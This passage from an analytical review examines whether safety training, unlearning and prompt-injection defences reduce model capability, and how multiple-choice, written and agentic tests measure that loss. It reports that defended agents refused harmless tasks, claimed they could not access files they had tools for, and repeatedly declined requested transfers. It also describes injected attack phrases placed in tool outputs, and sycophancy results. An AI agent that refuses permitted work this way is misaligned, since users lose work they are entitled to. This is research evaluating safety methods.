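On ordinary multiple choice, the filtered model seems to have kept about half of its knowledge, but on completion it does no better than guessing. Shortcuts explain little of this difference. Removing them lowers both models' scores, but the share of knowledge the filtered model appears to have lost stays almost the same. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the difference either. When O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects, both gained about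 2 points on the robust questions. A more likely explanation is that seeing the options together lets a model use partial knowledge, for instance to eliminate two of them.

The completion result is weaker evidence than it looks. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so filtering had little room to lower its score. The model also still ranks four supplied answers in the completion format, so the test measures recognition under harder conditions, not writing.

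Question format can change which safeguard looks better. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal activity. Circuit breaking suppressed hazardous knowledge slightly better on multiple choice, while filtering did slightly better on completion.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested written answers, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens within documents, then trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on the remaining data. Both kinds of filtering brought the largest models close to chance on two multiple-choice medical exams, but the models' written answers to common health questions differed more. Token filtering lowered a judge model's ratings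 of correctness by a factor of 10 according to the text, or up to 20 according to a figure caption, while document filtering had a milder effect. When two models both score near chance, a multiple-choice test can hardly distinguish them, even if one writes noticeably better answers.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering did little damage outside medicine in either format. Multiple-choice scores barely changed, apart from a slight loss in biology with token filtering, and answers to everyday written instructions showed no major loss. The researchers tuned separate versions of each model for multiple choice and for chat, so this is not a strict comparison of formats, but it is evidence against the idea that any large intervention will leave a hidden loss in writing.

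### Damage outside the target

Filtering shapes a model from the start, whereas unlearning removes knowledge from a finished model and so resembles safety training more closely. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve unlearning methods and also measured what happened to unrelated abilities. Two of the methods show the difference between formats best. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the unwanted text less probable, and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activity on that text towards a random pattern. On Qwen2.5-14B, the two methods left these scores:

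| Test of other abilities | Format | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 72% | 76% |
| MathQA | Multiple choice | 51% | 53% |
| GSM8K | Written answer | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval | Written answer | 14% | 45% |

NPO and RMU differ by 2 points on MathQA, a multiple-choice test of mathematical word problems, and by 90 points on GSM8K, which has similar problems but requires written answers. A developer who ran only the multiple-choice tests would conclude that NPO had done about as little harm as RMU, although the NPO model could no longer solve any of the GSM8K problems. This is the most striking result in favour of the view, and it comes from a form of safety work.

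The table is a limited measure of the safety tax. The multiple-choice and written tests contain different questions, and Fan and colleagues give no scores for this model before unlearning, so the table compares two unlearning methods rather than showing the change from unlearning. Multiple-choice tests did sometimes show the damage. On a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the MMLU score was 46% after NPO and 60% after RMU. The collapse in writing was also easy to notice. Asked one biology question without options, the NPO version of Llama repeated the same meaningless string.

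The same breakdown makes it harder to measure how much hazardous knowledge was removed. On hazardous multiple-choice questions, both versions of Llama scored close to chance, with 28% after NPO and 27% after RMU. On written questions, 2% of the NPO version's answers and 16% of the RMU version's contained the correct information, compared with 70% for the original model. The NPO version's lower written score doesn't establish that NPO removed more knowledge, because a model that writes gibberish fails every written question, even if it still knows the answer.

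Fan and colleagues also tested methods that teach the model to decline questions about the unwanted subject. One of them uses DPO to make a refusal more probable than an answer, which is very close to ordinary safety training. It kept GSM8K and IFEval scores near their original levels, but its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, was not clearly better than those of NPO and related methods. If anything, MMLU made the method look more harmful than the written tests did, so it did not hide a loss in written answers here.

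Another method, IDK+AP, directly maximises the probability of a fixed refusal, and it damaged general ability much more. A short phase of DPO beforehand reduced the damage. The effect on writing therefore depends heavily on how the model learns to refuse, and refusal training does not necessarily cause a hidden loss.

### Scores that survive without the evidence

A multiple-choice score can also stay high after a model loses an ability, because part of the score never depended on that ability. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) gave Gemini 3.6 Flash the questions and options from six tests of video understanding but withheld the videos. On average, the model kept 51% of its accuracy, or 29% of its margin over chance. On EgoSchema, where chance is 20%, it scored 80.6% with the videos and 47.6% without them. On Perception Test, where chance is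 31.6%, it scored 82.6% with the videos and 37.8% without them.

Replacing the videos with a black screen gave nearly the same results as withholding them. When the researchers showed the videos but hid the questions and options, accuracy fell to about chance, so the useful cues were in the wording. If safety training destroyed a model's ability to understand video but left its use of language intact, the model could still score around 48% on EgoSchema. Someone who took 20% as the floor would then conclude that nearly half of its video understanding had survived.

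Piercy and colleagues also had three systems search each video step by step, showing them the options only when it was time to answer. In all 18 combinations of system and test, the score was within 3.4 points of the score with options visible from the start. The options therefore did little to improve the search for evidence. They helped almost entirely at the final answer, which is also where pruning hurt performance in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

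In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue against the format in general. They say that picking an answer tests whether a model can validate answers, while most uses of a language model require it to generate them, and that models are not consistent across the two. They estimate that only about 7% of requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations ask for an evaluation or comparison, yet 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 were multiple choice. They also cite research on students who chose the right option but revealed misunderstandings when they had to write. They propose either removing the options and asking for a short answer, or keeping them and also grading an explanation of the choice.

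Some of the evidence cited for this view suggests the opposite. A model may know the answer but fail to match it to the right letter, and its choice can change when the options are reordered. If safety training made such errors more common, a multiple-choice test would exaggerate the loss instead of hiding it.

### Why evaluators keep using multiple choice

Balepur and colleagues want to keep the multiple-choice format. Comparing a letter with a key takes few resources and gives the same result every time. Having people or models judge free conversations is hard to extend to every subject, difficult to reproduce and easy to game.

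In the video study, Piercy and colleagues had two models judge the same written answers, and the share marked correct differed by up to 12 points. SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's average by about 7 points, so switching judges between checkpoints could easily produce a false loss of that size or hide a real one. Using one judge throughout removes this problem, although that judge may still favour one checkpoint's style. Multiple-choice scores can also depend on how replies are graded. One test's official scoring program accepted only a bare letter and scored a run at 17.3%, while a program that also accepted letters in brackets scored the same replies at 50.8%.

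Multiple-choice tests also often rank systems in the same order as written answers do. Piercy and colleagues compared four systems on six tests, which gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Counting from their results, the same system did better in both formats in 28 comparisons when one judge graded the written answers, and in 27 when the other did. The two judges agreed with each other on the better system in 31. They therefore disagreed about the same written answers in 5 comparisons, more than half as many as the 8 or 9 in which the formats disagreed.

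This is a good reason to use multiple choice when choosing between systems that differ in overall ability, but a weaker one when comparing a model before and after safety training. The two checkpoints may know the same things and differ mainly in how reliably they write them down, which option scoring does not measure.

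## The view that losses are largest when a model must act over many steps

In a task like the fuel workbook, a mistake at any step can ruin the result, while a multiple-choice question offers only one chance to go wrong. If safety training makes a model slightly less reliable at everything, the loss should be small on single questions and large on long tasks. Researchers have measured very large losses in agents, but several of those losses begin with the model's first action, before errors can add up, and some depend on details of the training data that developers can change.

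### How small losses add up

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, all of them have to succeed, and each succeeds with the same probability *p*, whatever happened before. Then

task success = *p*ⁿ

If *p* is 99% and each task has 20 steps, the model completes 82% of its tasks. If safety training lowers *p* to 97%, the model completes 54%. The measured safety tax would be 2 points on a test of single steps and 27 points on a test of whole tasks.

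| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 97% per step | Points lost | Share lost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 9 | 10% |
| 20 | 82% | 54% | 27 | 34% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% | 39 | 64% |

The share lost keeps growing as tasks get longer, but the loss in points peaks at around 54 steps and then shrinks because the original model increasingly fails too. The same calculation applies to tasks without tools, such as writing a solution to a competition problem, where every step must also be right. It therefore predicts larger losses for agents only if their tasks are longer.

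Real agents rarely meet these conditions, mainly because they can often recover from an error. If a model can retry each failed step once, and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the probability that both attempts fail is 0.01 × 0.01 before safety training and 0.03 × 0.03 after it. Over 20 steps, task success then falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%, so one retry per step almost eliminates the loss.

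Retries don't help when the cause of the failure persists. A model that refuses to open a file will probably refuse again. But failures of this kind also tend to cluster in particular tasks, which makes them compound less over many steps. If a model fails every step of 3% of its tasks and no step of the others, its average success rate per step and its success rate per task are both 97%, however long the tasks are.

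Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. Its manual analysis of failed runs found something similar in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for assistants with tools), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). These estimates are rough because judging whether a single step was correct is partly a matter of opinion. Self-conditioning matters most in tasks where a model can try again after a mistake, because it makes the second attempt less likely to succeed than the first.

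### Agents that fail at the first action

Li and Zhao make the boldest case that safety training ruins agents. They used 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles files, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace messages, and allowed up to ten steps per task. They tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B without a defence and after two kinds of training against prompt injection. StruQ fine-tunes a model on 50,000 examples that use tags to separate instructions from outside data. SecAlign applies DPO to 30,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, the worse reply carries out a planted instruction. Li and Zhao also tested Meta SecAlign, a defended model that Meta built on Llama-3.1-8B.

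The tasks were harmless, but the researchers added a phrase resembling an attack to about 30% of the tool outputs. These phrases cannot have affected the first action, which the model chooses before seeing any tool output.

| Base model | Defence | Valid first action | First action refused | First action invalid | Completed | Timed out |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% | 13.4% |
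| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 85.6% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

In one task, the user asks for the quarterly report in the documents folder. The undefended Llama lists the files, finds the report and finishes in two steps. The SecAlign version replies that it cannot access files, although its instructions list the tools for doing so. The agent software treats this reply as a recoverable error and prompts the model to try something else. The model keeps refusing until it reaches the ten-step limit.

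Li and Zhao call this a cascade, in which a single failure repeats until the model fails the task. The model has a persistent tendency to refuse or to write malformed actions, which is a different mechanism from small independent errors compounding over many steps. A single-step test would reveal this tendency just as well.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on the base model. Li and Zhao's abstract reports timeouts on 99% of tasks for defended models and 13% for undefended ones, but the 99% is for Mistral and the 13% is for Llama. Mistral already timed out on about half of its tasks without a defence, so SecAlign roughly doubled its timeouts.

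### How many tasks the agents really completed

The results for the StruQ version of Llama are hard to reconcile with the idea of a cascade. Its first action was valid in only 22 of the 97 tasks, yet it completed 78. It therefore recovered from an invalid first action in at least 56 tasks, about three quarters of the 75 that began with one. If retries repeated the first failure, as Li and Zhao argue, the model could not have completed more than 22.

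Mistral with SecAlign has the opposite problem. It began 52 tasks with a valid action but completed only one. In Li and Zhao's example, it checks a bank balance and then declines nine times in a row to make the transfer the user asked for. The added phrases may have contributed to such late failures. The first action therefore predicted the outcome poorly. With SecAlign, Llama and Mistral had almost the same share of valid first actions, but Llama completed 64% of its tasks and Mistral 1%.

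On both base models, StruQ produced far fewer valid first actions than SecAlign but completed more tasks. It may be easier for a model to correct a malformed action after an error message than to reverse a refusal, but this is only a guess based on two models.

A more basic doubt is whether Li and Zhao counted wrong results as completed tasks. Their definition of completion requires a correct result, so a run that finishes with a wrong one should be neither completed nor timed out. But the completed and timed-out columns add up to 100% for every model. Either no model ever finished a task incorrectly, or the completed tasks include wrong results. Another passage in the paper supports the second reading, because it describes how the software recognises completion even when the result is wrong.

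The high scores support the same conclusion. An undefended 8-billion-parameter model completed 86.6% of the tasks. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, measured 59.8% on AgentDojo for an undefended 70-billion-parameter Llama and 79.4% for GPT-4o. The agent software differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain why the small model scored higher than both.

The step counts raise the same suspicion. Li and Zhao report that the StruQ version of Llama finished 41.2% of tasks, or 40, within two steps. Since only 22 tasks began with a valid action, at least 18 must have begun with a failed one and ended at the next step, too soon to have used a tool. It is hard to see how those results could be correct. However, the step counts are too unreliable to settle the matter. For the undefended Llama, the reported distribution allows an average of at most 4.8 steps per task,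 but the paper gives 5.32.

"Completed" is therefore best read as "the agent reported that it had finished". The rise in timeouts is still a deterioration, since an agent that never finishes is useless. But the change in correctly completed tasks could be larger or smaller than the change shown in the table.

Li and Zhao checked whether StruQ's invalid actions came only from the tags it had learned to write. Their software removed the tags before reading an action, and they inspected the outputs by hand and found that most invalid ones had other faults, such as refusal text or missing parts. However, they give no counts, and a model able to select the right tool can still write the action in the wrong form.

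Neither of Meta SecAlign's two scores measures a safety tax, because Li and Zhao did not test Llama-3.1-8B, the model it was built on, without a defence. In the first run, Meta SecAlign completed 85.6% of tasks, one task fewer than the undefended Llama-3-8B (86.6%). In the second, Li and Zhao marked tool outputs as untrusted in the way Meta intended, and it completed 89.7%.

Most importantly for the question of format, the study includes no single-turn tests of ability. Its single-turn prompts are attacks and harmless technical texts, and it scores only whether the model refuses them. StruQ made Llama refuse 70.5% of the 61 harmless texts, so the damage also appeared in a single turn, although Li and Zhao had selected those texts because defended models refused them. The study does not show whether the same training would have lowered scores on MMLU or written mathematics by as much.

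### One model in all three formats

Chen and colleagues ran the comparison that Li and Zhao's study lacks. They had helped develop SecAlign and had reported that it did negligible harm to useful abilities. When they applied it to the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and added agentic tests, they found substantial harm. The last column below gives the loss as a share of the original score, after subtracting 25% for guessing on the two multiple-choice tests.

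| Test | Format | Before | After SecAlign | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 86.3% | 85.8% | 0.5 | 1% |
| GPQA | Multiple choice | 50.0% | 46.0% | 4.0 | 16% |
| AlpacaEval2 | Written replies | 44.2% | 38.7% | 5.5 | 12% |
| SEP | Written replies | 62.1% | 51.6% | 10.5 | 17% |
| WASP | Web navigation | 62.2% | 45.9% | 16.3 | 26% |
| AgentDojo | Tool use | 59.8% | 6.2% | 53.6 | 90% |

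This is the best evidence for the view, because the model and the safety training are the same throughout, and scores fell more on both agentic tests than on any other test. A developer who looked only at MMLU would have concluded that SecAlign caused almost no capability loss.

However, compounding does not explain the collapse on AgentDojo, because the model failed before taking its first step. SecAlign's training examples always placed the unwanted instruction at the end of the outside data, and Chen and colleagues found that the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes last, after the developer's general instructions, so the model ignored the request and returned an empty reply.

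They then made two changes to the training. They moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning of the data, and they replaced the example replies, which an older model had written, with replies from Llama itself. Either change alone left the AgentDojo score at 15.5%, but both together raised it to 84.5%. With both changes, the other scores were 85.9% on MMLU, 48.0% on GPQA, 44.7% on AlpacaEval2 and 59.5% on WASP. The new version resisted attacks about as well as the old one or better.

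The agentic score collapsed in both partial versions, but which of the other two formats did worse depended on the version. When Chen and colleagues used Llama's own replies but left the planted instructions at the end, the multiple-choice score on GPQA fell to 38.9%, losing 44% of its margin over guessing, while the written-reply score on AlpacaEval2 fell by only 1 point. When they moved the instructions but kept the old replies, GPQA scored 50.5%, slightly above its starting value, and AlpacaEval2 fell to 40.6%.

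It would be wrong to read the final 84.5% on AgentDojo as a gain in ability over the original 59.8%. The logs showed that the undefended model often failed to make a usable tool call or kept restarting the same calls, and the defended model did so much less. Chen and colleagues could not determine why. The gain did not recur in three other models, where the revised training cost about as little in every format:

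| Model | MMLU | GPQA | AlpacaEval2 | AgentDojo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.7 → 70.6 | 37.9 → 37.9 | 54.1 → 55.1 | 43.3 → 42.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.0 → 89.7 | 81.3 → 79.3 | 72.1 → 70.7 | 89.7 → 87.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 85.9 → 85.3 | 57.1 → 54.0 | 42.7 → 43.0 | 56.7 → 54.6 |

AgentDojo scores fell by 1 to 2 points, which is one or two tasks out of 97, and GPQA scores fell by up to 3 points. If long tasks always magnified small losses, the agentic scores should have dropped more clearly.

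### Refusals and tool calls

Defences against prompt injection teach a model to ignore certain instructions. Ordinary refusal training can also damage tool use. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) found this with the small model Qwen3-4B in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*. They fine-tuned it on AgentAlign, a set of 18,749 examples of refusing harmful agent requests and using tools harmlessly. After training, the model safely handled 91.4% of harmful requests at the start of a conversation, up from 44.1%.

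Its accuracy fell from about 86% to 65% on API-Bank, which compares a model's tool calls with reference calls. On the multi-turn part of BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, it fell from 64% to 17%. That test has 200 tasks that each require several actions in order, and a task counts as completed only if the final state of the simulated environment is correct.

Compounding errors would produce roughly this pattern. If a task consisted of three independent calls and each succeeded 86% of the time, the model would complete 64% of tasks. At 65% per call, it would complete 27%. The measured 17% is lower, but API-Bank and BFCL contain different tasks, so the comparison shows only that compounding is plausible. The harmless examples in AgentAlign may also have caused part of the loss by teaching the model a way of calling tools that works poorly on BFCL. To separate the two causes,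 someone would have to train another copy of the model on the harmless examples alone.

Another experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that some losses in tool use involve no loss of ability. They left the models' weights unchanged and filled the conversation history with 20 harmful requests and short refusals. Llama-3.1-8B then lost 8 points on multi-turn BFCL and 20 on API-Bank. Across seven models, the average losses were 4.3 and 2.4 points. When the history instead contained 20 ordinary tasks that the model had carried out, average scores barely changed, so the length of the history probably did not cause the losses. Because their weights were unchanged, the models still had their abilities and had only become less likely to call tools. Refusal training could have the same effect more permanently.

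### What a judge of helpfulness measures

Most harmless requests to an agent leave out some detail, and a safer agent may stop to ask about it. Plaut (2026) studied this kind of safety in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* using ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. After each run, another model rates the agent's safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

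Plaut used DPO to train four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of runs that differed in safety, helpfulness or the average of the two. Half of the tasks were used for training and the other half for testing. Two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, rated the runs, and each trained model was evaluated by the judge whose ratings had not been used to train it. This guards against models that learn to please one judge.

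After safety training at the stronger of two settings, the average safety rating across the four models and both judges rose from 1.35 to 2.39, while the average helpfulness rating fell from 2.22 to 1.48. Across all the training variants, changes in safety and helpfulness were negatively correlated (R² = 0.77). Training on both goals at once produced a result that fit the same linear trend. Further training for helpfulness did little to reverse the shift, leaving 84% of the safety gain in place on average.

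Across the runs that Plaut collected for training, safety and helpfulness ratings were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01), and GPT-5 scored around 2.5 on both. An agent can earn full marks on both by using its tools to find out what is safe and then carrying out the task. The trained models did not learn to do this reliably, and Plaut leaves open whether the cause is DPO, too little data or something deeper.

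A lower helpfulness score doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost an ability. The judge rates how likely it is that the agent accomplished the task, so an outright refusal usually scores 0 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. In one task, the user wants a larger dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, for a patient but doesn't say how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the records, and it received 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, the same model asked the user to confirm the dose and received 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. Its helpfulness score fell because it behaved more sensibly, and nothing suggests that it had lost the ability to update a medical record.

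A lower rating can therefore mean that the agent refused, asked a question, or tried and failed, and only the last is plainly a loss of ability. Plaut ran no separate ability test that could tell them apart. The drop in helpfulness also differed by judge, averaging about 1.0 in the models that Qwen 3 32B rated and about 0.5 in those that GPT-5 mini rated. The two groups of models had learned from different ratings, so the gap may come from the training as well as from the judge.

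Some of the decline may be unrelated to safety. Training Llama 3.1 8B only for helpfulness also lowered its helpfulness rating, from 2.36 to 2.07 with one judge and from 2.15 to 1.83 with the other. DPO on ToolEmu apparently made this model somewhat less helpful whether the goal was safety or helpfulness. The other three models held steady or improved slightly after helpfulness training, so their losses after safety training are easier to attribute to safety.

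### Agents that kept most of their ability

In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in a simulated environment to train models to carry out harmless requests with tools, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation before sensitive actions. They conclude that safety and usefulness can improve together, and cite a 7-billion-parameter model whose BFCL score fell only from 95.3% to 91.3%.

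That is the most favourable of their four results on public tests. The table compares the original models with versions trained against both malicious users and malicious tools.

| Model and test | Before | After | Points lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7B, BFCL | 95.3% | 91.3% | 4.0 |
| 7B, BFCL-Live | 75.2% | 54.7% | 20.5 |
| 14B, BFCL | 95.5% | 67.3% | 28.2 |
| 14B, BFCL-Live | 74.8% | 42.2% | 32.6 |

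The larger model lost more on both tests, and a loss of 20 to 33 points is hard to describe as preserved usefulness. But on the researchers' own test of harmless requests, scores rose from 56.0% to 92.5% for the smaller model and from 75.0% to 94.6% for the larger. The training reward may explain the contrast, because for harmless requests it checked that the model made a well-formed tool call without asking for confirmation, but not that the call was the right one. Such training could easily make a model readier to act but less accurate in choosing tools. The paper's text also gives scores for the original 7B model that disagree with its table, which is another reason for caution.

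Sha and colleagues use BFCL to measure how accurately a model calls tools, which provides little evidence about long tasks. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied much longer tasks by training Qwen3.5-9B to operate a desktop computer from screenshots, with mouse and keyboard. They measured ability on OSWorld, which allowed up to 50 steps per task, and safety as the share of risky tasks in which the agent avoided a harmful outcome.

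The original model completed 41.80% of the OSWorld tasks, and the model trained on ability and safety together completed 49.72%. This is no evidence of a negative tax, because most of the training examples were demonstrations of ordinary computer tasks. The useful comparison is between versions that had the same number of training steps but different mixtures of examples:

| Training examples | OSWorld tasks completed | Harmful outcomes avoided |
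|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.03% | 6.70% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.48% | 67.70% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.21% | 66.70% |
| Ordinary tasks and safe handling of risks | 53.19% | 13.00% |
| All three kinds | 49.72% | 66.30% |

Adding refusals lowered the OSWorld score by about half a point, too little to distinguish from chance, while the share of harmful outcomes avoided rose tenfold. If the refusals had lowered success at each step from 99% to 97%, a task that used all 50 steps would have become almost two thirds less likely to succeed, so any damage per step must have been far smaller. The safety score counts both deliberate refusals and failures that happened to prevent harm, but OSWorld success barely changed, so a general loss of capability cannot explain the improvement.

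The amount and kind of safety data mattered more than the length of the tasks. Adding more refusals to the mixture lowered the agent's task completion rate by about 5 points without preventing any more harm. In the full mixture, Kang and colleagues used only 81 refusals among 2,740 examples, along with 460 in which the agent noticed a hazard, such as a fake website, and still finished the task safely.

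## The view that the test procedure creates much of the measured loss

An evaluator has to turn a model's replies into a score, and a fault in that step can look exactly like lost ability. It distorts the safety tax only if it affects the two checkpoints differently:

measured tax = true tax + (error before − error after)

Each error is the measured score minus the score the model would get if the procedure measured its ability perfectly. If a strict answer key lowers both checkpoints' scores by 5 points, the errors cancel out. If safety training makes replies wordier, so that the key lowers the score by 5 points before training and 9 points after, the measured loss is 4 points too high.

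Researchers have documented several faults in test procedures that are large enough to create much of the measured loss. There is much less evidence that these faults explain the known losses, because most of this research compares finished models or question formats, not the same model before and after safety training.

### When the first letter is not the answer

First-letter scoring takes the most probable answer letter as the model's choice, which works only if the model would begin its reply with a letter. A chat model may instead begin with "Sure" or a refusal, and the most probable letter may then differ from the answer it writes.

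Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested six chat models of the time on MMLU questions, asking for a single letter. They measured how often the most probable first letter differed from the answer in the written reply.

| Model | Letter and reply disagree | Accuracy, written reply | Accuracy, first letter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
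| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

First-letter scoring lowered every model's score, by 6 and 7 points for the two smaller Llama models. Wang, Ma and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is especially bad in models heavily fine-tuned on conversations or safety data. If a checkpoint's scoring error grew during safety training from about that of Mistral 7B v0.2 to about that of Llama 2 7B, first-letter scoring would show a loss of almost 6 points that had not happened.

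That case is hypothetical, because the study includes no earlier checkpoints and the Llama and Mistral models differ in much more than safety training. The error also doesn't always grow. Refusal training barely changed the letter-scored MMLU results of Jeung and colleagues' two models.

Scoring models by their written replies can also produce a false loss. Llama 2 7B refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject of MMLU, so it failed the whole subject under this method. First-letter scoring, which ignored the refusals, gave it a much higher score. Evaluators also need a reliable way to find the answer in a reply. On survey questions about public issues, simple text matching classified 55% of replies correctly, while a model fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled replies classified 99% correctly.

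First letters are also more sensitive to the prompt than written answers are. When Wang, Ma and colleagues included a sample answer of "C" in the instructions for the survey questions, Llama 2 70B's most probable first letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a different instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt, except in a Mistral model. That model's first letters usually matched its written answers, so the two methods were about equally robust.

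### A model that answered "A" 98.6% of the time

Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, found an extreme failure of letter scoring. They compressed Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, by restricting the weights in its main layers to three possible values. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 44.72% to 22.97%, and it answered "A" to 13,852 of the 14,042 questions. A model that almost always gives the same letter will score close to 25% regardless of its capability.

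Malik and colleagues tested whether the compressed model still had the knowledge and had only lost the ability to choose the right letter. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the correct answer from the model's internal activity. The probe's accuracy was 43.76% on the original model and 26.68% on the compressed one, where chance is 25%. The compressed model therefore seems to have lost most of the knowledge too, or at least to hold it in a form that a simple classifier can't read. Further fine-tuning reduced the share of "A" answers to 48%, but the model's accuracy rose only to 24.31%.

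Malik and colleagues then switched to scoring the full text of each option. The compressed model scored 27.3% on MMLU and the original 27.0%. The 22-point loss disappeared only because the original model now scored close to chance as well. A new scoring method can measure a loss only if it works on the earlier checkpoint.

A test can hide a loss in the same way. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, both models scored exactly 62.7%, the score a model gets by always giving the more common answer. Someone who compared only the two scores would report that compression had not harmed reading.

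Compression of this kind damages a model far more than safety training usually does, so similar failures are probably rare in safety research. An evaluator can also easily catch them by counting how often each checkpoint picks each answer letter.

### The same questions with and without options

The most detailed study of the test procedure is the one by Gringras, who put 220 questions to five models in both multiple-choice and free-response format. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the tests measure knowledge, and the other three measure safety-related behaviour. For these three, the score is the share of unbiased, truthful or non-sycophantic answers. (A sycophantic answer agrees with the user's opinion to please them.)

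| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Free response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% |

Removing the options lowered the MMLU score by 9 points but raised all three safety scores. The difference on facts about AI was small, but ten questions are too few to show that format makes no difference there. The plausible range runs from 16 points lower in free response to 15 points higher. Showing that the scores are equal would require an equivalence test, which sets the largest acceptable difference in advance.

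The two formats also had different scorers. Gemini 3 Flash judged the free responses, with separate instructions for each test, and lenient judging could explain some of the higher safety scores. A model-run audit of 30 free responses on BBQ found no lenient verdicts. GPT-5.2 also agreed with 90% of the scores in a sample of 198 replies, but those replies came from a different part of the study. Gringras considers a blinded human check of the free responses a stronger test.

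Guessing and faulty questions explain much of the MMLU difference. Correcting for guessing lowers the multiple-choice score from 85.4% to 80.5%, which cuts the gap from 9 points to about 4. Three of the 50 questions were also faulty because they still referred to options that the model could no longer see. The model sometimes asked for the missing information, and the judge marked the reply wrong. When each model answered directly, without extra software, removing these three questions reduced the gap from 8.8 points to 6.0. If accuracy on the remaining 47 questions was around 85%, correcting for guessing would remove about 5 more points and leave a gap of roughly 1.

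Gringras compared question formats only on finished models, so none of the differences in the table is a safety tax. If a 9-point gap between formats was the same before and after safety training, both formats would show the same loss.

The differences between models give a rough idea of how much such a gap might change. On MMLU, multiple choice had an advantage of 7 to 11 points in every model, although the models came from five different companies. If the gap varied no more than this between two checkpoints, the procedure could create a format-specific loss of at most 4 points. That is much smaller than the losses of Huang and colleagues' models, but larger than many of the others, including the 1.5-point loss on MMLU that Sun, Zhang and colleagues reported.

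For sycophancy, the difference between formats ranged from 3 points in GPT-5.2 to 33 in Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple choice, and Opus 4.6 in free response. Safety training aims to change sycophancy, so a before-and-after comparison could depend heavily on the format.

### Faults in the testing software

In a larger experiment with 60,112 scored replies, Gringras also tested models inside scaffolds, the software that organises a model's calls into a longer process. One scaffold, called map-reduce, has the model split a question into parts, answer each separately and combine the results. It lowered the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 83.5% to 64.2%.

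Some of this loss appears to come from the scaffold software changing the questions, rather than from working in several steps. When the model split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so most of the work was done without them. Gringras put the options back in 200 test cases. Opus 4.6 had answered 189 of these safely without the scaffold and 157 with it. With the scaffold and the options restored, it answered 186 safely. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss in four of the five models. It recovered none of the loss in Llama 4, so missing options do not explain all of the loss.

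A similar fault occurred in tests of commercial agent frameworks. The program that loaded the BBQ questions omitted the answer options, so the models never chose "unknown", the correct answer when a passage doesn't contain the information. For a while, the frameworks appeared to have made the models much more biased.

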